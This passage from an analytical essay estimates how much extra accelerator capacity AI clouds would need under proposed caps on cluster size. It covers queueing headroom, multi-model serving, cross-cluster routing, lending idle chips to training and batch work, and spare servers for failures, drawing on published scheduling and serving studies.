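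This comparison still understates the disadvantage of small clusters. The same share of requests wait, but delayed requests wait longer in a small cluster because fewer instances are about to become free. If a request takes 17 seconds to answer, the average delayed request waits 0.3 seconds in the large pool and 2.8 seconds in a cluster of 16. To match the large pool's average wait over all requests, each small cluster would need 19 instances, or 80 percent extra capacity.

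### Requests that share an instance

The table also assumes that an instance answers one request at a time, but language models normally answer many at once. Each request takes up memory, which limits each copy of a model to tens of simultaneous requests, according to *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the limit is 20 requests per instance. A load of 1,000 instances is then 20,000 requests in progress, with a standard deviation of 141 requests, or 7 instances. One pool needs 1.2 percent headroom instead of 5 percent. A hundred isolated clusters need about 12 percent each, and rounding each cluster up to 12 whole instances brings the total to 1,200. That is 19 percent more capacity than the single pool needs, down from 52 percent, and rounding accounts for almost half of the 19 percent.

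Bursts have the opposite effect. If requests come in clumps that make the variance four times the mean, the headroom doubles. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cover both cases with a more general rule that capacity should equal mean demand plus β standard deviations. An analyst with a production trace can measure the standard deviation directly, for the whole fleet and for each proposed cluster, without assuming a particular distribution.

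### Peaks that clusters share

The √k in the rule depends on demand being independent across clusters. Office workers in one country all start at about the same time, and pooling does not average that out. If every cluster peaks at two in the afternoon, the pool has to cover the same peak, and the formulas should use the average load during that busy hour. Both fleets then have the same problem of idle accelerators at night, and the value of those accelerators depends on whether the cloud can lend them to other work.

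Unpredictable surges shared by all users make the pool less efficient, which narrows its advantage over separate clusters. If a common factor, such as news that sends everyone to their chatbots, moves all demand up or down with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the variance for a pool with a load of 1,000 rises from 1,000 to 11,000, and the headroom it needs rises from 5 to 17 percent. For a cluster with a load of 10, the variance rises only from 10 to 11, so each of the hundred clusters needs 55 percent headroom. The extra capacity the clusters need compared with the pool falls from 45 percent under the square-root rule to 32 percent.

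If r is the correlation between the demands of any two clusters, division multiplies the headroom by:

√(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

The multiplier is √k with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. In the example, an r of 0.09 cuts the multiplier for 100 clusters from 10 to 3.2.

Pooling demand across time zones also smooths it. Xia and colleagues examined requests from five regions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Load varied over the day by a factor of 2.88 to 32.64 within individual regions, but by a factor of only 1.29 across all five combined. Buying enough instances for the combined peak would cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak, so isolated regions would cost 68 percent more. In experiments with their own router, the saving was 25 percent, which corresponds to 33 percent more for isolated regions. A region whose load varies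 33-fold probably has few users, so the 68 percent figure may be too high for a big commercial service.

Clouds that serve one country have less to gain from pooling demand. In the three American regions studied in *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), requests from Microsoft's interactive products rise and fall in a common daily cycle. An owner of isolated clusters could also get part of the benefit of pooling by assigning each cluster customers from several continents.

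### Jobs that need many accelerators at once

Queueing is worse for training jobs than for requests because each job takes a large part of a cluster. Suppose every job needs 128 accelerators and lasts ten hours on average. An isolated cluster of 256 can run only two jobs at a time, so its queue behaves like one at a shop with two checkouts rather than 256. Wang, Xie and Harchol-Balter (2020) make this point in *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs*, using an example in which each job takes half the servers.

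If the 16 isolated clusters are busy 80 percent of the time, a job waits almost 18 hours on average. A single cluster of 4,096 chips that is equally busy can run 32 jobs at once, and the average wait is 15 minutes. Cutting the average wait to an hour would take 43 isolated clusters instead of 16. Few owners would pay for that, so separation would mostly lead to longer waits. Under a network cap, 16 clusters that share one queue can still run 32 jobs at once, so the average wait stays at 15 minutes.

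Mixed job sizes add the blockage that Zhou and Wu observed, in which a large job at the front of the queue holds up smaller ones. Wang and colleagues prove that a first-come-first-served queue cannot grow without limit as long as the load, as a share of capacity, stays below:

1 − (largest job ÷ cluster size)

For jobs of up to 128 accelerators, that guarantees stability up to 97 percent load in a cluster of 4,096 but only up to 50 percent in a cluster of 256. Real clusters can often carry more than the guaranteed load, and backfilling helps. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (Grosof, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2020) shows that without backfilling, even two kinds of job can leave many servers idle while jobs wait.

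### Clouds that serve hundreds of models

So far we have assumed that every instance can answer every request. But a cloud that offers many models also has to keep rarely used ones available, and it cannot use one model's spare instance to answer a request for another.

Alibaba's model marketplace shows how many GPUs this can tie up. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.1 percent of the marketplace's 779 models drew only 1.35 percent of the requests but held 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs. Roughly 730 models thus held 5,300 GPUs, with each model on its own GPUs. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models. The median active model received no requests in 96 percent of the hours, and one model's burst often fell in another's quiet period. Demand for different models is therefore at least partly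 independent, which makes pooling worthwhile.

The obvious remedy is to give GPUs only to models that have a request in progress. Xiang and colleagues work out how many that would be. If requests for a model arrive at an average rate of λ per second and take T seconds each, the average number in progress is λT, and the chance that there are none is e^(−λT). With M models, the average number of active ones is:

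M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In the paper's example, each of 100 models receives 0.037 requests per second, or one every 27 seconds, and each request takes 16.79 seconds. About 46 models are active at any moment, although all 100 together receive fewer than four requests per second.

If users in ten isolated clusters all call the same 100 models, each cluster gets a tenth of the requests for each model. By the same formula, the average number of active instances per cluster is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.0621)), or 6.0, which makes 60 in total. That is 30 percent more than the 46 in a single cluster, because two requests for the same model now often land in different clusters and can't share an instance. More clusters would add little, because the average total can't exceed the number of requests in progress, which is 62.

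But a cloud needs capacity for more than the average demand. The next table shows how many instances would meet demand at least 96 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Average active instances | Instances needed | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool with 100 models | 46 | 55 | None |
| Ten clusters with 10 models each | 46 | 70 | 27% |
| Ten clusters with all 100 models each | 60 | 100 | 82% |

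A cloud provider would prefer to put each model in one cluster. Operational separation can prevent this, because customers in different clusters may want the same model.

For large models, the loss depends on how popular the model is. Suppose a fleet is split into 16 isolated clusters, each with users of a given model. If total demand would keep 2.5 copies of the model busy, a single pool needs 3 copies (before any headroom) and the separate clusters need 16. If demand would keep 25 copies busy, the pool needs 25 and the clusters need 32. At 250, they need 250 and 256, a difference of 2.4 percent. The extra copies would therefore matter little to a cloud that sells a few very popular models, but they would be a noticeable burden for a marketplace like Alibaba's.

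### Sharing one GPU among several models

Xiang and colleagues went further and let several active models take turns on the same GPU. Their system, Aegaeon, relies on the GPU generating text faster than users need it. Suppose three models each have users who expect a token every 0.1 seconds, and the GPU can produce one every 0.025 seconds. The GPU runs each model for 3 seconds, generating 120 tokens, then switches to the next. A full round takes 12 seconds, including 3 seconds of switching. At the rate users expect, 120 tokens also last 12 seconds, so users see no pause after the first token.

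Fast switching between models makes this possible. Restarting the software for a model with 13 billion weights took up to 26.9 seconds before the researchers improved it, and under a second afterwards if the weights were already in the server's main memory. In one deployment, Aegaeon used 213 GPUs to serve 47 models that had previously needed 1,192, a reduction of 82 percent.

That is not the cost of a cap, because the comparison is between private GPUs for each model and shared ones, and a small cluster can share too. In a test on 16 GPUs in two servers, Aegaeon served 70 models of modest size, each receiving one request every ten seconds on average. Much of the technique would therefore still work under a cap of 16 GPUs. However, the 213 GPUs formed one cluster across several regions, and Xiang and colleagues did not test how many they would need if they split it up.

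### Sending work to whichever cluster is free

All of these losses occur only when clusters are isolated from each other. Under a network cap, text requests can still pass between clusters, even over a 1-megabit link, so one router can treat a hundred small clusters as a single pool. The headroom for a popular text model then stays near the 1 to 5 percent that an uncapped fleet needs. This is the most important objection to the view that a cap would be costly, and I think it is largely correct for inference.

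Whole jobs can move in the same way before they start. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's training scheduler, which keeps one queue for tens of regions. When users chose regions themselves, demand from urgent jobs in the most overloaded region was 2.63 times its supply of GPUs. Placing data and jobs automatically reduced that ratio to 0.98. An isolated region with that much demand would have needed more than twice as many GPUs, even while other regions had room.

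Meta's case is relevant to a cap because its scheduler cannot split a job between clusters, and its largest region divides 20,000 GPUs among about 20 clusters, or about 1,000 each. Jobs still hold 98 percent of the GPUs on average. Half of the GPU workloads use 16 GPUs or fewer and 99 percent use 128 or fewer, so nearly all would fit under a fairly tight cap, although the largest uses tens of thousands. The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta always has low-priority experiments waiting to use idle GPUs and because its clusters are several times larger than the tightest proposals would allow.

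The scheduler has to hold each job until it knows which region has room. Choudhury and colleagues replayed eight hours of jobs in a simulator to compare their method, which keeps jobs in a global queue, with one that immediately sends each job to the region with the lowest ratio of demand to supply. Fewer than 1.3 percent of jobs missed their service targets at any time with the global queue, while up to half of the high-priority jobs missed theirs during busy hours when jobs were sent immediately.

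For the same reason, a rule about routing can cancel the advantage of a network cap. If the random routing in Lucid Computing's proposal ignores which pods are busy, each pod receives its own random stream of requests and behaves like an isolated queue, so the full √k multiplier applies again. Sending requests to each pod in turn is not much better. When Xia and colleagues did this with copies of a model, some copies used up to 2.64 times as much memory as others, because nobody can tell in advance how long an answer will be.

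Planning at this scale is feasible. *Chase* (Sandor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheduler that places both training and inference across regions and hours. It planned 200 jobs over 39 regions and more than 40,000 GPUs in under 25 seconds. It looks for cheap electricity, so the 27 to 35 percent it saved on energy in volatile markets does not measure how many chips are needed. A fleet of 23,000 pods would give a scheduler far more than 39 places to choose from, but the scheduler could handle the pods in groups, as Meta's does.

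### What limits routing

Training data is the main obstacle to moving jobs. Meta requires a job and its data to be in the same region, because reading from another region would leave expensive GPUs waiting. It copies popular data in advance, which raises storage use by 75 to 125 percent, so fewer than 0.1 percent of jobs usually have to wait for data. The median copy takes 2.1 hours, but a tenth of the transfers exceed 103 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days at 1 megabit per second. With links that slow, the clusters would need a shared store that each could read at full speed, if the rule allowed one.

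Jobs that have already started are harder to move. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) treats weeks-long training runs as fixed to their site and allows only some shorter jobs to move, such as fine-tuning and evaluation.

For inference, the router can only send requests to clusters that have the model. Jaiswal and colleagues assume that setting up a model takes about 10 minutes if its weights are stored in the same region and about 2 hours if they are not. A sudden surge may be over by then, so Microsoft's researchers forecast demand an hour ahead. Under a cap, the simplest solution is to store every model's weights in every cluster. The 779 models in Alibaba's marketplace average 25.1 gigabytes, so together they would take up about 20 terabytes, and the disk space would cost little compared with the accelerators. Copying them over a 400-gigabit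 connection would take less than seven minutes, so even Scher and Thiergart's occasional fast connection would be enough.

Conversations are also harder to move between clusters. While answering, a model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which it can reuse when the user replies. For one model with 72 billion weights, the cache takes 2.56 megabytes per token. The cache for a 1,000-token conversation would take 20 seconds to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and almost six hours over a 1-megabit-per-second one. The router would instead send the text and let the new cluster recompute the cache, which takes some extra computation. Routers therefore keep a conversation where it began when they can, and Xia and colleagues' router sends requests elsewhere only when the local copies of the model are full.

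Xia and colleagues put the delay added by distance at up to 200 milliseconds between regions, compared with about 300 milliseconds for a small GPU to read a 512-token prompt. The extra delay is noticeable before the first word appears but minor in an answer that takes many seconds. Between clusters in the same building, it is negligible.

The law can also forbid moving requests between regions. According to *HACO* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service lets requests go either to any commercial region in the world or only to regions within one geography. Jaiswal and colleagues avoided the legal problem by assuming that all their regions were in the United States. These restrictions exist even without a cap, so an estimate should start from one pool per legal area and apply the square-root rule to divisions within it. The law probably does not stop requests from moving between clusters in the same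 building.

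## Moving chips between inference and training

Routing reduces the number of spare accelerators a cloud needs at its busiest hour. At night, the cloud still has more accelerators than its users need, and the surplus earns nothing unless it is lent to other work. Most of the lending process takes place inside a single server, which limits how much a cap on cluster size interferes with it.

### The cost of each handover

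*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and its overhead. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, timed the steps on a server with eight Nvidia H20 chips, using GLM-5.2, a language model with 373 gigabytes of weights.

1. **Demand falls.** The service waits until no request has arrived for a set time, such as 30 or 60 seconds, and its accelerators stand idle meanwhile. A busier service can shut down one copy of the model at a time as traffic declines.
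2. **The service gives up its accelerators.** It keeps the weights in host memory, the server's ordinary memory, and clears them from the accelerators. This takes about 1 second. The first time takes 80 to 108 seconds because the server has to make the copy in host memory.
3. **A lower-priority job starts.** If the job is another model whose weights are already in host memory, loading takes 3 to 4 seconds. Starting GLM-5.2 from scratch takes 244 to 277 seconds.
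4. **Demand returns.** The lower-priority job leaves, which took about 2 seconds in Ant Group's test, and the first model reloads. A model with about 32 billion weights needs less than a second for this.

The first users to return bear most of the delay. In a four-hour test on one server, the median wait for the first word was under 0.2 seconds, but about 12 percent of requests took more than 2 seconds to produce a first word, and the slowest 1 percent took over 10 seconds.

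Alibaba's scheduler measures the work lost by stopping a training job as the job's number of GPUs multiplied by the time since its last checkpoint. Suppose an urgent job needs eight GPUs. Stopping an eight-GPU job 40 minutes after its last checkpoint would waste 320 GPU-minutes, while stopping a 16-GPU job after 10 minutes would waste only 160, so the scheduler stops the larger job. Li and colleagues found that their scheduler cut the completion time of low-priority tasks by 24 percent compared with one that randomly chose which jobs to stop and ignored past evictions when placing jobs. Under operational separation, the scheduler would have fewer jobs to choose from.

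For batch inference, the loss depends on how much of each interrupted request the server keeps. Shi and colleagues estimated the loss for long requests, with 32 running at once and a 30-second idle threshold. Restarting each request would waste 18 percent of the borrowed time. Sending the text generated so far to another copy of the model would waste 6 percent, and pausing the request and saving its cache in host memory would waste 2 percent. Pausing helps most with long texts, because rereading 128,000 tokens takes about a minute, while reloading their cache takes less than half a second.

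None of these steps requires a fast link to another cluster if each cluster already stores the models it needs. Host memory is the tighter limit, because the two models and the saved cache in the four-hour test used about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes.

### How much capacity changes hands

Alibaba's departments reserve GPUs for daily peaks, equipment failures and special events, and many of these GPUs are idle at night. Departments can lend them through a mechanism called Standby and receive a rebate. Standby replaces the department's program with a command that does nothing, but it keeps the software environment in place so the service can return quickly. Departments lend the most around midnight, up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and low-priority jobs use 90 percent of the Standby time on average.

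The scheduler, SpotGPU, fills these and other idle GPUs with discounted low-priority work. When the owner needs the GPUs back, the low-priority job has up to 60 seconds to save its progress and stop. Evictions take 13 seconds on average, and 95 percent finish within 48 seconds.

Li and colleagues credit SpotGPU with raising the allocation ratio from 68 to 93 percent across the fleet, and from 55 to 87 percent for Nvidia's H800. These figures compare the same fleet with and without its low-priority jobs, so they don't show how full it was before SpotGPU existed. Standby probably accounts for only part of the gain. If the midnight peak covers a single hour, it amounts to about 10,000 GPUs, or 6 percent of the fleet, while low-priority jobs hold 25 percent.

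If those jobs could not borrow GPUs, they would need their own fleet. At an allocation ratio of 93 percent, that fleet would have to be 27 percent as large as the existing one. This is within the 20 to 30 percent range that Google found when it separated user-facing and batch work. The high-priority fleet might be able to shrink a little, which would reduce the difference.

Lending is harder when demand comes in short bursts, as it does for rarely used models. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to 223 such services on 1,100 H20s. They required that fewer than half of a service's requests be delayed and that no more than 0.5 percent time out after 90 seconds.

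| Time to restore the service | Rule for when to lend | Share of GPU-time available to lend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | After 60 seconds without a request | 38% |
| 5 seconds | Best waiting time for each service | 46% |
| 240 seconds | Best waiting time for each service | Under 8% |

The first two results also subtract the time a borrower needs to load and leave. Under a stricter limit of 1 percent of requests delayed, only about 15 percent of GPU-time would be available, even with a five-second recovery.

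Shi and colleagues call these figures upper bounds. They assumed unlimited work for the borrowed GPUs, ignored fragmentation and treated all copies of a service as idle at the same time. They also selected services that received no more than one request every 20 seconds on a reference day, so a popular chatbot would have fewer idle periods. They excluded about 3,000 other GPUs that had no real traffic.

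Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, although 59 percent of the idle time fell in periods of more than an hour. An owner reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day. With the simple 60-second rule, at least 276 of the 1,100 GPUs were available at the same time in 95 percent of minutes. An isolated cluster with only a few services would have a much less steady supply.

Moving chips between inference and training is easier when a large service has a regular daily cycle. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an account of the Chinese company's serving system, covers 24 hours in February 2025. Inference occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. At night, DeepSeek used the spare servers for research and training.

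The difference between peak and average inference use is about 51 servers, or 410 GPUs. If research and training needed all of that capacity and had to run on separate GPUs, DeepSeek would need 18 percent more GPUs than its inference peak. The estimate uses data from one day, and DeepSeek doesn't report the size of the jobs that ran at night or how much time it lost in switching.

### Prices for the quiet hours

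Other companies also value being able to move accelerators between uses. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told investors that it was building a "fungible fleet," meaning that the same equipment can be used for any stage of AI work, including early and late training, synthetic data generation, and inference. Microsoft did not say how often it moves accelerators between these uses, so the statement is evidence of its strategy but not of the savings.

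Prices give some indication of what off-peak hours are worth. In August, DeepSeek (2026) introduced separate peak and off-peak rates, with the off-peak rate set at half the peak rate. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek wants developers and businesses to move work to less busy periods. The new rates were also a large price increase. A million output tokens from the smaller V4-Flash model had cost $0.28, and now cost $1.32 at peak and $0.66 off-peak.

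DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets peak hours at 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays. The other 79 percent of the week is off-peak, so a customer who can wait until evening pays half as much. Some sellers offer a similar discount without fixed hours. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* advertises half the real-time rate for delayed and batch jobs, which the seller can run when it chooses.

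### A 40 percent fall at night

A hypothetical cloud has 40,960 accelerators and runs each copy of its model on eight of them. All the accelerators are busy serving users for twelve hours a day. Demand falls by 40 percent for the other twelve hours, which frees 16,384 accelerators, and the cloud has just enough batch work and training to fill them. Running that work around the clock on separate accelerators would take 8,192 more, or 20 percent extra capacity.

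A network cap of 256 would divide the fleet into 160 clusters. At night, the router could send all users to 96 of them and empty the other 64, so the cloud would still have 16,384 accelerators free for other work. Permitted work would need no extra capacity except to cover any packing losses. However, the cloud could give a single training job no more than 256 accelerators, whereas without the cap it could give one job all 16,384.

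This works only if the router can concentrate users in some of the clusters. Shi and colleagues' system similarly sends requests to copies of a model that are already busy, so that other copies can sleep. Random routing, as Lucid Computing proposes, would leave some users in every cluster all night, so the free accelerators would be in smaller groups, much as they are under operational separation.

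Under operational separation, each cluster has to serve its own users. In a cluster of 256 accelerators, the number of copies needed falls from 32 to 19.2 at night. The cluster has to keep 20 running, which leaves 96 accelerators free. A training job that needs 128 would be legal, but no cluster would have room for it, even at night.

The next table shows the result for several cluster sizes. The last two columns apply to operational separation. In one, every cluster's customers have an equal share of the night work. In the other, the customers of half the clusters have all of it.

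| Cap | Largest night job, network cap | Largest night job, operational separation | Extra capacity, night work spread evenly | Extra capacity, night work in half the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,632 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 256 | 256 | 96 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 64 | 64 | 24 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 7.5% | 14% |
| 8 | 8 | None | 20% | 20% |

The fourth column assumes that night jobs are small enough to fit in the free groups. Above a cap of about 64, where the work runs matters far more than the size of the clusters. Below that, each cluster has too few copies for the cloud to match their number closely to demand. A cluster of eight has a single copy, which must keep running at night though it is only 60 percent busy. The cloud could lend out that cluster's accelerators only when requests stopped altogether, as they do for Ant Group's rarely used models.

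Some models need much larger groups of accelerators. DeepSeek used groups of 32 GPUs to read prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. Scher and Thiergart's suggested cap of 128 would rule out the 144-GPU groups, so DeepSeek would have to rearrange its serving system, probably at some loss of efficiency. An isolated cluster of 256 GPUs could hold one 144-GPU group and three 32-GPU groups. If demand fell by 40 percent, the operator could free only one 32-GPU group, an eighth of the cluster.

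The 20 percent maximum in the example comes from the size and length of the nightly fall. In general, if demand falls by a share s for a share n of the day, and a share m of the night work cannot reach idle accelerators, the extra capacity is:

s × n × m

With s = 0.4, n = 0.5 and m = 1, this gives 20 percent. The formula also assumes that the uncapped fleet would have filled the quiet hours completely. If work were available for only 90 percent of those hours, the maximum would be 18 percent.

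Real traffic can vary more than this. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a one-day Microsoft trace, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic. A fleet sized for that minute would leave 41 percent of its capacity unused on average. But part of that unused capacity comes from short bursts, and the cloud has to keep some accelerators ready for them.

Losing large night jobs may matter less than the table suggests. A training run that could use 16,384 accelerators only at night would take at least twice as long as one that could use them around the clock. A cap would also forbid a run of that size during the day.

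### Rollouts on borrowed chips

Reinforcement learning is a promising use for small groups of idle accelerators. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating rollouts is a form of inference, so many copies of the model can work separately. Gao and colleagues found that rollouts took more than 70 percent of training time in their tests.

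Demand for rollouts also varies, because training software may discard uninformative rollouts and request more. In one test, a training step produced up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the user had specified. A fixed group of GPUs would be too small for some steps and partly idle during others.

Gao and colleagues built a system, ROSE, that runs the extra rollouts on GPUs already serving users. It keeps both models in GPU memory to avoid reloading one after every burst, and it gives priority to user requests. They tested it with 16 to 48 GPUs for training and 16 to 64 for serving, using models with 8 and 32 billion weights. Average training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems limited to their own GPUs, and the user-facing service still met its response-time targets. The gain comes partly from using more GPUs, so it doesn't measure how much a fleet could shrink.

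The serving GPUs may be in another data center, connected at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. They need the new weights after every training step. More than 95 percent of the weights do not change in a typical step, so ROSE sends only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds at 20 gigabits per second.

A slower link could prevent this. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. If 5 percent of the weights change, the new values take up 3.2 gigabytes, not counting the data that identifies which weights changed. Sending them would take 26 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and seven hours at 1 megabit per second. In one test with the smaller model, a full round of rollouts took about seven to ten minutes. The gigabit link might therefore be fast enough, but the megabit link would leave the borrowed GPUs waiting most of the day.

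The rule may also forbid the traffic, whatever its speed. Clusters that generate rollouts for the same training job are helping to train the same model, which a cap is meant to prevent. A drafter who allows inference requests to cross between clusters should specify whether rollouts and updated weights may cross too. If those are forbidden, the whole job has to fit in one cluster.

The accelerators inside that cluster can still switch between inference and training. Near the end of a round of rollouts, a few long ones keep some GPUs busy while others sit idle. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system that moves the remaining rollouts onto fewer GPUs and starts training on the rest. This happens within a single job, so separating the cluster from others would not prevent it.

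Rollouts are less flexible than ordinary batch inference because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a paused rollout can leave the training GPUs waiting for its result. Their design therefore reserves a minimum number of accelerators for each rollout job and allows preemption only above that number. If rollouts ran overnight, some accelerators would have to stay on those jobs when users returned in the morning.

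### When the idle hours are already full

A defender of a cap could reply that batch inference and rollouts now fill most idle hours, so a cloud no longer needs large training jobs to keep its accelerators busy. Alibaba's offline inference supports this, since about 98 percent of it uses generative models and most of it can run on small groups of accelerators. Demand for computing also appears strong enough to use any spare capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of infrastructure "for many quarters", according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

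The reply is mostly right for a network cap. The scheduler can send batch work to any cluster with room, and the cloud loses little by giving up night jobs larger than the cap. The main exception is rollouts spread over several clusters, if the links between those clusters are slow or the rule forbids them.

Even during a general shortage, demand follows a daily cycle, so a cloud can be short of accelerators at two in the afternoon and have too many at two in the morning. DeepSeek's discount suggests that customers still value off-peak hours less, although part of the discount may serve to attract people who would not pay full price at any hour.

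Under operational separation, however, a cloud loses more capacity the more useful work it could have run on its idle accelerators at night without the cap. A cloud with little batch work would lose almost nothing, because those accelerators would have stood idle anyway.

The owner could avoid some of this loss by planning ahead. If the rules allow one customer to use several clusters, a publisher with ten million articles to summarize could open an account in every cluster and divide the articles among them before the work begins. Nothing would have to move between clusters afterward. Batch inference is easy to divide, so the 10 to 11 percent in the table could fall close to 1 percent for caps of 64 or more. But the cloud would have to predict how much room each cluster will have that night, and a mistake would leave articles waiting in one cluster while accelerators sat idle in another.

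## Spares, networks, buildings and staff for each cluster

Servers break, so a cluster that has to supply a fixed number of working servers needs spares. One large pool can keep proportionally fewer spares than many small clusters, for the same reason that it needs less headroom for demand. Small clusters may also need their own control servers, buildings and staff. The one saving is on the network, which is simpler in a small cluster.

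### Spare servers

Suppose each server is down 1 percent of the time, failures are independent, and a cluster may be short of servers no more than 1 percent of the time. If a cluster needs K servers, has s spares, and each server is down with probability q, the chance that it has enough is:

Σ C(K + s, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(K + s − j), summed from j = 0 to s

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j servers out of n. A cluster that needs ten servers and has no spare has too few working servers 9.6 percent of the time. One spare cuts that to 0.5 percent. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through this case for data centers in space. A pool that needs 1,000 servers has about ten down on average, and 18 spares keep it within the limit. The small clusters therefore need spares equal to 10 percent of their required servers, compared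 with 1.8 percent for the pool.

The next table repeats the calculation for servers with eight accelerators each, using a higher failure level of 3.83 percent from a real cluster. It shows extra capacity relative to the pool of 1,000 servers.

| Servers needed | Accelerators | Spares, 1% down | Extra capacity, 1% down | Spares, 3.83% down | Extra capacity, 3.83% down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1 | 10.5% | 2 | 18.4% |
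| 32 | 256 | 2 | 4.4% | 5 | 9.5% |
| 512 | 4,096 | 11 | 0.3% | 32 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 18 | None | 56 | None |

The limit applies to each cluster separately, which understates the spares that small clusters need. With 100 clusters of ten servers and one spare each, at least one cluster is short of servers about 40 percent of the time. Keeping all 100 at full strength 99 percent of the time would take three spares each, or 30 percent more servers than with no spares.

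If the cap counts spares, a cluster at the cap has to set them aside from the servers it already has. A 256-accelerator cluster that keeps two of its 32 servers in reserve has 240 accelerators for work, too few to run two 128-accelerator jobs at once.

Under a network cap, only a job that fills its cluster needs a spare there, because the scheduler can restart user requests and small jobs in another cluster. If jobs that fill their cluster made up 30 percent of the work in 256-accelerator clusters, the extra capacity needed at the lower failure level would fall from 4.4 to about 1.3 percent.

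### Failure rates and repair times

The share of servers that are down is the failure rate multiplied by the time each one stays out of service. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each interruption took one server out of service for four days, 0.9 percent of servers would be down at any time, close to the 1 percent assumed above. The share for this job was probably lower, because hardware caused only 78 percent of the interruptions and a restart fixed some of the others.

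Other records give lower and higher figures. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that servers with A100s and H100s are available 99.5 percent of the time, based on 67 hours between failures and a repair time of only 0.3 hours. Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfinitePOD*, followed a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs for 160 days and found that 3.83 percent of its servers were down on average, with a 99th percentile of 7.22 percent. If failures were independent, the 99th percentile would have been about 6.4 percent, so the formula slightly understates how many spares a cluster needs in a bad week.

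Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working Korean training cluster of 63 servers with eight B200s each, 60 for training and three as spares. The formula also gives three spares for 60 servers if 1 percent are down. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. A few bad machines can use up all the spares in a cluster this small, whereas a large pool can retire that many with little effect.

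*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulated a job that needed 4,096 servers and found that a working pool of 4,160 was enough, a reserve of 1.6 percent. The inputs were illustrative, and the simulated cloud could also take servers from a second pool that ran other jobs in the meantime, which an isolated cluster could not do.

Repair time can matter more than cluster size. Suppose many small clusters in one building share a stock of spare servers, and a technician can swap a broken server in four hours. At Meta's interruption rate, 0.04 percent of servers would be down at any given time. A cluster of 32 servers with no spare of its own would be short a server 1.2 percent of the time, just over the limit.

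The draft treaty's 14-day notice rule would prevent such quick swaps if the replacement came from another site. If servers were out for 14 days, 3.2 percent would be down and each cluster of 32 would need four spares. Outside suppliers can cause similar delays. In the cluster that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, repair time depended mainly on the servicing schedule of the company that repaired the accelerators.

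A fixed set of servers with no replacements allowed would fare worst. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If those rates are per server and no failed server could return after repair, a pod would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its servers within a year.

### One broken chip in a group that must be whole

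Some training methods divide each layer of a model among a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. If one accelerator fails, the rest of its group may sit idle. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, calculated the effect for a cluster of 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64. With 0.1 percent of the GPUs broken, usable capacity fell to 94 percent, because the roughly 32 failures disabled about as many groups. Keeping such a job at full size would take 7.6 percent more GPUs as spares.

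Shou and colleagues compared several designs by replaying their failure record with jobs that needed groups of 32 GPUs. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks wasted 9.67 percent of the GPUs, Google's TPU v4 wasted 10.30 percent, and their own design wasted 0.44 percent. Most of the loss in Nvidia's racks comes from the eight GPUs left over in each rack after two groups of 32, since smaller jobs could not use them in this comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running low-priority work on those eight until they are needed after a failure. The company had to recover 103 times in a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs.

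Larger groups can also leave fewer working GPUs idle. In an example from Shou and colleagues, two groups of 32 GPUs each have one broken GPU, and every job needs 16. Each group can run one job, which leaves 30 working GPUs idle in total. A single group of 64 with the same two broken GPUs could run three jobs and leave 14 idle, but a cap of 32 would rule it out.

Each server in Google's TPU v4 system controls four chips, so a job on 1,024 chips needs 256 servers at once. If each server is available 99 percent of the time, all 256 servers in a fixed set are available together only 8 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, the figure rises to 77 percent. *TPU v4* (2023) describes Google's solution, optical switches that can join any healthy blocks of 64 chips. With these switches, most job sizes ran reasonably well even when each server was available only 99 percent of the time.

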